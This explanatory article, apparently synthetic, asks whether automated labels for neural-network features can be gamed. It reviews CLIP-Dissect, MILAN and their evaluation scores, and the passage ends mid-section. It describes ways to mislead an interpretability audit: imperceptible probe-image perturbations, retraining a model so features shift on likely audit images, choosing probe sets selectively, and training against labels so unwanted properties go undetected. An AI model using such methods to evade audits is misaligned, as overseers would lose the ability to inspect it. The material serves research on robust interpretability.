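# Can automated feature labels be gamed? How labels from vision-language models hold up when models or images are optimized against them

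## How does a vision-language model label a feature?

Automated feature labeling methods describe in words what an internal part of a neural network responds to. A network that classifies photographs passes each image through layers of numerical units. Training, not the developers, determines what each unit does. Some units respond to things a person can name, such as dog faces, buses or printed text. A large network contains many thousands of units, so researchers write programs to label them. Most recent programs rely on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together.

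Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used the labels to find units that responded to human faces, even in networks trained on photographs with the faces blurred. They also used the labels to find and delete units that responded to misleading text, which made an image classifier more robust. An auditor could check somebody else's network this way, which would give the network's owner a reason to care what labels its units receive.

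### Features, activations and top images

A unit outputs a number for each image, called its activation, and a high activation means a strong response. In a convolutional network, a common design for vision, a channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers that labeling programs usually average into a single value. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything inside a network that gives one number per input, including single neurons, channels, and directions (weighted combinations of many neurons). Here, "feature" means any of these, and "target network" means the network they belong to.

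Labeling programs infer a feature's function from its activations on images, not from the network's weights. They run a collection of images, called the probe set, through the target network and record the feature's activation on each one. Most of the evidence for a label comes from the few images with the highest activations, called the feature's top images.

A single word is a poor fit for some neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Their proposed explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a second, smaller network that takes the activations of one layer, a list of numbers x, and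 rewrites them as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on measure how active each one is for the given input, and b is a constant. Training penalizes reconstruction errors. In the simplest version it also penalizes the total activity, which pushes most of the f values to zero, so a few active features describe each input. Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model, focusing on 4,096 features that their SAE extracted from a layer of 512 neurons.

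*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied the technique to images. It scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, with a maximum score of 1. The best original neurons in the layers it examined scored 0.01. One type of SAE, with no more features than the layer had neurons, scored between 0.57 and 0.73.

Researchers have recently begun to dispute again whether SAEs are needed for this. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He attributes the original model's hard-to-interpret neurons to its architecture and to weak tools. In language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron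 contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The labeling methods work with either neurons or SAE features because they require only a number for each image.

### How CLIP puts images and words in one space

Many labeling programs rest on CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the two kinds of embedding have the same length, so that one can compare an image directly with a phrase. The comparison is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings u and v:

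cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths. The value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. Of these N² combinations, N are real pairs and the rest are mismatches. The training objective turns each image's similarities into probabilities over the texts in the batch and rewards a high probability for the true one. It does the same for each text over the images. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to match each image to its own text over 32,767 others. Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict captions word for word, but it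 learned too slowly. Predicting only which text belongs to which image was four times as efficient as a simplified version of caption prediction.

Training produces a joint embedding, a shared space in which a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". The training objective rewards using anything in the picture that helps to pick out its text, whether or not it is the object a person would point to.

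### Picking a label from a list: CLIP-Dissect

Network Dissection, the 2017 method that began automated labeling in vision, compared each feature's activations with images in which people had marked the content pixel by pixel, so it could assign only concepts that someone had marked. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the hand-marked images with CLIP. It takes a target network, a probe set of N unmarked images and a list of M candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common words in English. It then works in three steps.

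1. CLIP embeds all the images and all the words, and the program fills a table of N rows and M columns with their similarities. The target network plays no part in this.
2. The target network processes the same N images, and the program records the feature's activation on each. These N numbers form the activation vector. CLIP plays no part in this.
3. The program compares the activation vector with every column of the table. The word whose column matches best becomes the label.

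Matching the vector to the column by cosine similarity works badly. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Each output unit stands for one class, so the right label is known. With ImageNet's validation photographs as the probe set, cosine matching found the right class name for 15.9 percent of the units, and their preferred score found it for 95 percent. They suspect cosine matching gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the feature.

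Their preferred score, SoftWPMI, starts by converting CLIP's similarities for an image x into probabilities over the word list, written p(t | x) for a word t. Each image also receives a weight w(x), an estimate of the chance that it is a true example of what the feature detects. The top image gets 0.998, the weights fall in a straight line to 0.97 for the hundredth image, and all the rest get zero. The score of a word is then

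score(t) = Σ log(1 + w(x)·(p(t | x) − 1)) − λ·log p(t)

with the sum running over the probe set. An image of weight zero adds log 1, which is nothing, while an image of weight close to one adds roughly log p(t | x). The final term makes a deduction for words that would suit the top images of other features in the layer just as well, and λ sets its size (Oikarinen and Weng use 1).

Two properties of this formula matter for gaming. First, it uses only 100 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set as evidence of what a given feature detects. Second, the probabilities for each image add up to one across the word list, so the formula chooses the word that fits better than the others on the list, even if it fits poorly. CLIP-Dissect can even name things that are not in the probe set. When the probe set contained no dogs, it still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 output units that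 detect dog breeds.

### Writing a label: MILAN and its successors

Hernandez and colleagues' method, MILAN, composes a description instead of picking one. It takes the 15 images that activate a feature most strongly and marks the region in each where the activation is in the feature's top 1 percent. A captioning model then proposes descriptions of what the marked regions have in common. To train that model, the researchers showed human annotators such sets of regions for about 20,000 units in seven networks. Three annotators described each unit, which produced some 60,000 descriptions. The method was meant to capture features like one the researchers found in a scene-classification network. That feature responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone.

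Captioning models tend toward safe, general phrases. To counter this, MILAN ranks each description d by its pointwise mutual information with the set of regions E:

PMI(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term is the log-probability that a person would describe these particular regions with d, and the second is the log-probability that a person would use d for any neuron. In an invented example, "animals" has a probability of 0.20 for these regions and 0.10 in general, so it scores 0.69 (in natural logarithms). "Grass near animals" has a probability of only 0.05 for these regions but 0.001 in general, so it scores 3.91 and becomes the label. In practice, subtracting the full second term produced clumsy text, because it also lowers the scores of words like "the", so Hernandez and colleagues cut the term to a fifth of its size. At that weight, "animals" would have the higher score in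 the example (−1.15 against −1.61), so MILAN favors specific wording only mildly.

More recent describers (the models that produce or select labels) use general-purpose language models to write the labels. In Describe-and-Dissect (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*), one model captions each top image and GPT-3.5 Turbo condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the choice among the five depends largely on how strongly those pictures activate the feature. In *Through the LENS* (2026), a vision-language model receives the top examples directly, each with an importance score, and is asked to identify the pattern they share. It is told to give a summary even when the examples look like noise, so a component with no clear meaning still receives a label.

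Some other describers also receive images that resemble the top images but don't activate the feature, as Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) propose in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. Others generate and test labels over several rounds, as in *LINE* by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) and *AnyBottle* (2026).

### A worked example

A simplified score for each candidate word multiplies the feature's activation on each image by the image's similarity to the word, then adds up the products over the probe set. With embeddings of length one, this is close to the rule Bouanani and colleagues' method uses when the contrasting images are left out. In an example with invented numbers, the probe set has five images and the list has two words.

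| Image | Activation | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "grass" | Adds to "dog" | Adds to "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dog on a lawn | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.270 | 0.225 |
| 2. Dog on a sofa | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.224 | 0.096 |
| 3. Empty meadow | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 4. Street | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 5. Coffee cup | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.521 | 0.359 |

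"Dog" wins by 0.521 to 0.359. The meadow is the best picture of grass in the set, but the feature hardly responds to it, so it adds only 0.027 to the total for "grass". Most of the 0.162 margin comes from the dog on the sofa, the only image that shows a dog away from grass. Without that image, "dog" would still win, but only by 0.297 to 0.263.

### Where the label can be influenced

*Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes a pipeline that the older labeling methods share. A program finds the level that counts as a high activation for the feature, marks the image regions above that level, and compares those regions with the candidate descriptions. The first two steps depend on the probe set and the target network, and the third uses the describer. Somebody can influence the label through the probe set, the target network, the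 describer, or the training objective that shaped the target network.

Whoever supplies the probe set can influence the label most directly. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor looking for neurons that respond to particular skin colors. The auditor cannot collect suitable images for every task, so he accepts them from the developer and checks them by eye for tampering. A developer with a biased model could then supply images with perturbations, changes to the pixels too small to see. An outsider who intercepts the images on their way to the auditor could do the same. To compute useful perturbations, either attacker must know how each pixel affects the feature's activation, which in the straightforward case requires the target network's weights, but neither needs to know the describer's matching formula. In the example, lowering the activation on the sofa picture to 0 and raising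 the one on the meadow to 0.4 is enough for "grass" to win by 0.344 to 0.342. Leaving images out is cruder and requires only a rough idea of what the feature detects.

An altered image can also affect the describer without changing the target network's response. Suppose a change to the dog on the lawn raises only the image's similarity to "grass", by 0.19. "Grass" gains 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171 and beats "dog" by 0.530 to 0.521. The same change to the meadow would add only 0.019, too little to change the label, so the altered image has to be one that activates the feature strongly. An outsider could supply such an image, because Oikarinen and Weng note that unlabeled images from the internet can serve as a probe set, and anyone can put images on the internet. The outsider must know or guess which describer the auditor uses and what sort of picture will end up among the top images. The describer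 is often easy to guess, because OpenAI published CLIP's weights and many labeling programs use CLIP or models like it. The person who runs the labeling can change the label without altering any images, since a word that is missing from the candidate list cannot win. In the example, removing "dog" from the list would change the label to "grass".

The developer of the target network can retrain it so that chosen features respond differently to the images an auditor is likely to use, while the network's outputs stay almost the same. Researchers call this model manipulation. As with the perturbed probe set, the feature's activation rises on the meadow and falls on the sofa, but here every image is genuine. Collecting the probe set independently therefore does not protect an auditor if the developer can predict roughly what it will contain, which is not hard when standard collections such as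 ImageNet are in common use. The developer also needs some idea of how the labeling works, but presumably does not need to know the exact describer, since any describer will tend to give a feature a different label when its top images change.

Labels can be gamed through the training objective without anyone intending it. A developer with good motives might add a penalty to training whenever a label, or a similar measurement of the network's activations, indicates an unwanted property. Training then changes the weights in whatever way lowers the penalty. The network may stop computing the property, or it may keep computing it in a form that the measurement doesn't detect, and the penalty is equally low in both cases. This can happen with any score that varies with the weights, even if the training process has no information about the labeling method. A developer who trains twenty networks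 and releases the one with the most reassuring labels also optimizes against the labels, though more weakly.

### When a label counts as gamed

A label is gamed when pressure at any of these points makes it misdescribe what the feature does on the inputs that matter.

Oikarinen and colleagues hold that a good label describes what a feature does well enough for a person to tell which inputs activate it strongly and which do not. In their example, a feature responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" is too narrow because it leaves out the cat, and "animal" is too broad because it also covers the three pictures that don't activate the feature. Only "pet" covers both dogs and the cat while excluding the other animals. A label can therefore be gamed by making it too broad, even if it is still true of the images that activate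 the feature most.

The standard concerns only inputs, so a label may omit what a feature contributes to the network's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a language model that promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically written label for the same neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

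"The inputs that matter" are those the network will process in use, or those the auditor's question is about. The phrase is needed because a label can be accurate for the probe set and wrong everywhere else. In the perturbed-image example, the feature has an activation of 0.4 on the altered meadow, and "grass" fairly summarizes its behavior on the altered set. The label is gamed because the feature still responds to dogs in ordinary photographs.

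Suppose instead that the developer retrains the network until the feature responds to grass in any photograph and ignores dogs. The label "grass" is then correct, even if the developer meant to deceive. Another feature may now detect dogs, and the auditor will have to look for it. Gaming is harder to notice when the label stays the same. Retraining might make the feature respond to human faces as well as dogs. If the probe set contains no faces, the label will still be "dog", and it is gamed because it leaves out the response to faces.

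Counting changed labels is an imperfect way to count gamed ones. It misses a feature that has started responding to faces but kept its old label, and it includes harmless shifts, such as from "dog" to "puppy". A better test is to run the feature on new, unaltered images like those the network will process in use. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend judging labels on different images from those used to produce them, though their aim is to avoid overfitting.

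Many experiments with attacks on vision-language models show only that a perturbation moves an image's embedding. The label changes only if that movement is enough to overcome the margin between the candidate labels. If the altered picture of the dog on the lawn had gained 0.10 in similarity to "grass" instead of 0.19, "grass" would have reached 0.449, and the label would still have been "dog".

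## How reliable are the labels when nobody is attacking them?

Even without an attack, a feature's label can change with choices such as the image collection, the describer and the method of scoring candidate labels. An attack has to change more labels than these choices do, or change them to something the attacker picked in advance. One of the most detailed studies of how much the choice of inputs affects labels used sentences instead of images.

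### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The language model BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most strongly, much as labeling programs do with images. They ran several text collections through the same unmodified network and compared the results for neuron 221.

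Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or plans for a football stadium in 2006. Among about 198,000 sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A label based on only one of these lists would fit that list consistently but fail on the other two.

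To find out how common this is, the researchers added a fourth collection, a random sample of Wikipedia, and prepared sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons), or ten random sentences. Two people examined each set without knowing whether it held top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the 25 neuron sets, 82 percent of the 33 random-direction sets and 14 percent of the 29 random sets, though these samples were small. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

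The most troubling result for labeling is that the top sentences for random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though there is no reason to think BERT uses random directions for anything. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network represents that concept in that neuron or direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of the space in which BERT places sentences. Each collection occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its position. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences that lie farthest in a given direction all come from one edge of the region, so they are often neighbors and share a topic. The same direction can therefore seem to represent a different topic in each collection, even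 though it need not represent either one.

The researchers checked this by comparing distances. The distances among the top sentences were more like those between close neighbors when annotators had seen a pattern than when they had seen none. The annotators were also a source of error. One found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, and another found 0.56.

In the Quora collection, the most outlying 1 percent of sentences also filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the outliers. But if image collections are similar, someone who altered a few unusual pictures could affect many labels at once.

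Some of BERT's directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7 percent by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. But most of the patterns a person would find in one collection do not hold in the others.

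### Choosing a probe set can choose the label

Bolukbasi and colleagues left images to future work, but a later study found a similar effect in them. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used Network Dissection to label ten neurons of one vision model twice, once with each of two standard image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Some neurons got the same or similar labels both times, but others got very different ones. The suspected cause is that the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images, so ADE20k provides far less evidence that a neuron responds to dogs. Ten neurons are too few to estimate how often labels change.

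Somebody can therefore choose a label by choosing the probe set, without altering anything. Network Dissection limited this freedom because it needed images with hand-marked concepts. CLIP-Dissect removed the limit by letting users combine any images with any word list. Oikarinen and Weng present this as an advantage, which it is for an honest user.

The Inception neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would probably be labeled "car" if the probe set contained street photographs and "cat" if it contained photographs taken in people's homes, even with genuine images and a describer that works as intended. A developer who preferred one of the labels could try several public collections and report only the one that produced it, and an auditor who checked the pixels for tampering would find nothing. Either label is misleading if the network will process both kinds of photograph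 in use.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections. This would expose the cat-and-car neuron if one collection had many cats and another had many cars. The same practice would make attack experiments easier to interpret. A researcher who perturbs the probe images and counts the changed labels should also report how many labels change when the program uses a different set of clean images.

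### What the top images leave out

Labels can mislead even when the probe set is a good sample of what the network will process, because most methods, including CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, use only a neuron's highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that in vision models these activations account for a very small percentage of the neuron's causal effect on the network. The images that cause lower activations are often very different from the top images and can't be reliably predicted from them.

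Suppose, for example, a feature has an average activation of 0.95 on 100 pictures of dogs, 0.3 on 4,000 pictures of carpets, and zero on everything else. The top-activating pictures are all dogs, so the label is "dog". But the dogs contribute only 95 to the feature's total activation, while the carpets contribute 1,200. If the feature's influence on later layers is proportional to its activation, carpets account for about 93 percent of it. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, which here would give "dog" a large weight and "carpet" a smaller one.

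The most extreme input can even be unlike anything the feature normally responds to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) repeats an example of a neuron that responds to random visual noise, like the static on an old television. A program that computes the ideal input for this neuron may produce a plain gray square. Gray is the average of all the noise images and mathematically the most probable single image, but no actual static looks like it.

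A clear label also doesn't mean that a feature matters much. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. The networks hardly needed such neurons, and some performed better with fewer of them. An auditor who reads only the clearest labels may therefore be studying neurons the network could do without. However, the experiments covered only preferences for whole classes, not every kind of nameable feature.

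### Scores that cannot detect a wrong label

Researchers usually defend a labeling method by scoring its labels. The scores have weaknesses of their own, which Oikarinen and colleagues studied in both vision and language models. They apply three common scores to their example of the "pets" neuron, which responds to three of six animal pictures (two dogs and a cat):

- Recall is the share of the activating images that fit the label.
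- Precision is the share of the images fitting the label that activate the neuron.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Label | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three activating images show animals. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other labels. The weakness of recall matters in practice because a very common way to check labels is to show people the top images and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so a vague label does well on it.

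The researchers turned the example into two general tests. They started with a feature whose correct concept they knew and a list marking which inputs contain it. In the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the positive entries to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive entries by adding random ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of the features in every version of the tests.

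Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds). Recall never fell in the extra-labels test, and precision fell for only 46 percent of real features in the missing-labels test. Results were inconclusive for WPMI, the family of scores that includes CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI, because it passed with some settings but not others. In a separate comparison on neurons with known functions, correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones.

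A scoring method that otherwise passes a test can fail it when the sample is poor. Several well-known studies of language models measured correlation on a mix of random inputs and the inputs that activate a feature most. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test. Suppose a feature detects a concept present in 0.2 percent of inputs, and a bad label also covers another 0.2 percent that do not activate the feature. Half of the inputs the label covers are wrong, but 25 random inputs include only 0.05 of these wrong cases on average. About 19 samples in 20 therefore include none, and on those samples the bad label scores as well as the right one. SAE features are often this rare, so the problem is worse for them.

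Scores that rely on generated images have the opposite bias. They treat the prompt as the list of what a picture contains, but this list is always incomplete. For example, a picture made from the prompt "dog" may also show grass. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such evaluations can use only scores that fail the missing-labels test and so favor narrow labels. Describe-and-Dissect chooses among its candidates partly by how strongly generated pictures activate the feature, so it presumably inherits some of this bias. Anyone who reports that labels survived an attack should say which score they used, since recall would not detect a shift from "pet" to "animal".

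### The same meaning in another script

A good label should still apply when the content stays the same and only its form changes. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian text on SAE features of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model from Google. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other letter by letter without changing the words or their meaning.

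Karne took 300 sentences, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and paired every version with a rewording, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence for comparison. This made 3,600 texts in all. Karne first tested whether the model has features for meaning. When the model processed an English sentence and a Russian rewording of it, on average 39 percent of the features active for either were active for both, compared with 13 percent for unrelated sentences.

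Karne took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, and tested features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian rewording and whose labels described a topic rather than a language or writing style. If such a label is accurate, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature was inactive.

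| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The labels stayed fairly reliable when English sentences were reworded, especially in the later layers. They were less reliable in Serbian, and in the last layer tested the features missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Labels from a second describer gave nearly the same ratios between the scripts, so the cause is probably in the features. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text most common in training. Serbian accounts for less than 0.3 percent of web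 pages, and Cyrillic is the less common of its two scripts online.

The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than it looks, because the selection favored features that were active in English and Russian. This bias doesn't affect the comparison of the two Serbian scripts. Karne also read the features only at the last position in each sentence, so some of the "missed" features may have been active earlier, and in other cases a different feature may have been active instead.

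It is uncertain how far this result applies to vision. A feature labeled "dog" might respond to photographs and ignore drawings, and a probe set of photographs would not reveal it. But images have no exact equivalent of changing the alphabet, since a drawing of a dog differs from a photograph in much more than its style. The result matters for gaming because a label does not show which inputs it fails on. A developer who knows that an auditor will test only common kinds of image could therefore game the audit without changing the label.

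### Features that no label fits

Sometimes a label fails because the feature has no coherent meaning to describe. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that helps people sort out why labels fail. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9b, another Google language model. Three describers labeled every feature, and a program gave every label three scores. Three experts then worked through the features separately for about two hours each. Each made 138 to 168 judgments by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgments sorted the remaining features.

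Across their sessions, the experts judged 45 to 51 percent of the features to be well explained. They judged another 43 to 46 percent to be noisy, meaning the examples that activated them had nothing evident in common. Labels missed a real pattern, such as a shared word ending or topic, in only 5 to 9 percent of the features. A better describer would therefore have fixed only a small share of the failures in this SAE.

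A few failures were visible only when an expert compared two features. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. Each label was accurate, but an auditor who relied on the first feature to find all words beginning with "sta" would have missed "state", one of the most common.

These percentages are rough. To check them, Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 features, which a language model and one of the researchers labeled more slowly. The hand-made judgments agreed moderately well with the reference set, but the classifier's agreed much less. The reference set also partly reflects one researcher's opinion. Still, the experts agreed that noise was the main problem, and they recognized 67 to 87 percent of the noisy features in the set.

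When the researchers replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, the program recognized only 10 percent of the noisy features and classified 58 percent of them as well explained. An auditor who keeps only the labels with good scores would therefore keep many that describe nothing. These labels are probably also the easiest to change, since no candidate fits much better than the others and a small change in the scores could put a different one first. The proportions come from one layer of one language model and may be quite different in vision. Still, an attack experiment should report separately on features whose original labels were good, because changing the label of a noisy feature does little harm.

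### Does intervening on a feature settle the matter?

All the checks so far compare a label with the inputs that activate the feature. Researchers often propose to remedy this with a causal test, in which they change the feature inside the network and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tried this on labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a language model. On most tasks, the neurons selected by their labels had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Changing a single neuron did not alter the model's behavior on any of the tasks, because the concepts were spread over hundreds of neurons. So a failed causal test does not prove that a label is wrong about the inputs.

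A successful test can mislead too. The usual technique, activation patching, runs a model on one input while inserting activations from another. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after receiving some activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, those activations seem to carry the location. To test one direction v (with length one), a researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v. If b stands for the activations on the input that the model is running on, and a for those from the other input, the result is

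patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can appear to succeed for a direction that plays no part in the normal computation. Its simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

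The hidden values for the input 1 are (1, 0, 1). Patching from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second units, adds 2 to each of those units. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output is what we would see if the direction carried the input, but the patch produced it by using the variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second one, which never happens in normal operation.

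Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off just as John hands something to somebody, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified which parts of the model keep track of the order of the names, and one layer contributed almost nothing. The researchers searched this layer for a direction that, when patched, would make the model prefer the wrong name. The best direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but by only 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. Patching the whole layer did not reduce the preference at all. A direction in the model's main pathway, through which all the information has to pass, cut the preference by 140.7 percent (over 100 means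 that the preference reversed on average), and still by 127.5 percent after the corresponding removal.

The developers of the search method disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they applied the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. Part of that unit's direction also lies among the combinations of units that don't affect the output. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so this unit also fails the test.

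Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The supposedly illusory direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The percentage reduction in the model's preference for the right name can look large even when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50 percent but the answer stays the same. In a further experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues think this design would find a direction almost anywhere. They accept that the geometric situation is common, but they see it as a fact about how networks represent information and not as an illusion.

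The reply weakens the removal test for false directions. It does not restore the inference that Makelov and colleagues criticized, because in the small network a patch still succeeds along a direction that carries no signal when the network runs normally. Both sides found that the name order is easy to locate in the main pathway and nearly absent from the disputed layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in such pathways and confirming the result by other means, for example by finding which parts of the model write to the direction.

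The misleading directions are relevant to labels under optimization pressure because a search adjusted them until they did well on a causal test. The test had become a target, although nobody meant to deceive. A feature that a researcher chose for other reasons and tested afterwards is less likely to mislead in this way. The experiments covered only language models, but the argument depends on little more than a layer whose activations have more dimensions than the next step can use. Vision transformers, including some versions of CLIP's image network, contain many such layers.

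## Can small changes to the probe images change the labels?

Changes too small to see can alter most of the labels that older methods produce. Srivastava and colleagues were the first to measure this directly. They labeled channels of two image classifiers, altered some of the probe images, relabeled the channels with the same program and counted the labels that changed. The classifiers were a version of VGG16 that recognizes scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The labeling methods were Network Dissection, which picks a concept from a fixed list, and MILAN, which writes a phrase.

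### Moving a neuron's response to another concept

These methods share three steps, and the attack interferes with the first two. The first step sets an activation threshold, which in Network Dissection is the level that only 0.5 percent of positions in the probe images exceed. The second marks the image regions above that threshold. The third compares the marked regions with outlines of the concepts in the images and picks the concept with the highest IoU (shared area divided by combined area).

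Srivastava and colleagues average a neuron's activation over the pixels that show a given concept. Call this average A_old for the concept in the current label and A_new for the one the attacker wants to see instead. For each image x, a program searches for the change δ that minimizes

A_old(x + δ) − A_new(x + δ)

while no color value moves by more than a limit ε. Color values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each one move up or down by four steps. The program calculates how every pixel affects the difference, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, cuts back any shift beyond the limit, and repeats.

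In an invented example, a neuron's average response is 0.8 on buses and 0.1 on beds, a difference of 0.7. If small changes to the images bring the averages to 0.3 and 0.6, the difference becomes −0.3, and the neuron now responds most strongly to beds. The pictures still show buses and beds in the same places, and the outlines are still correct.

The attacker needs to alter only pictures that contain one of the two concepts. Most concepts appear in less than 5 percent of the probe set, so this is usually less than 10 percent of the images. Altering so few is enough because the label depends on little of the data. Network Dissection counts only 0.5 percent of positions, and even 4 percent of the images contain eight times that many.

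An attacker who has no outlines can instead use the regions where the neuron activates on clean images. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, this changed 46 percent of Network Dissection's labels at a limit of 6/255, compared with 96 percent when the attacker had the outlines. A labeling service therefore cannot protect itself just by keeping its outlines and matching formula secret.

### Random noise does much less

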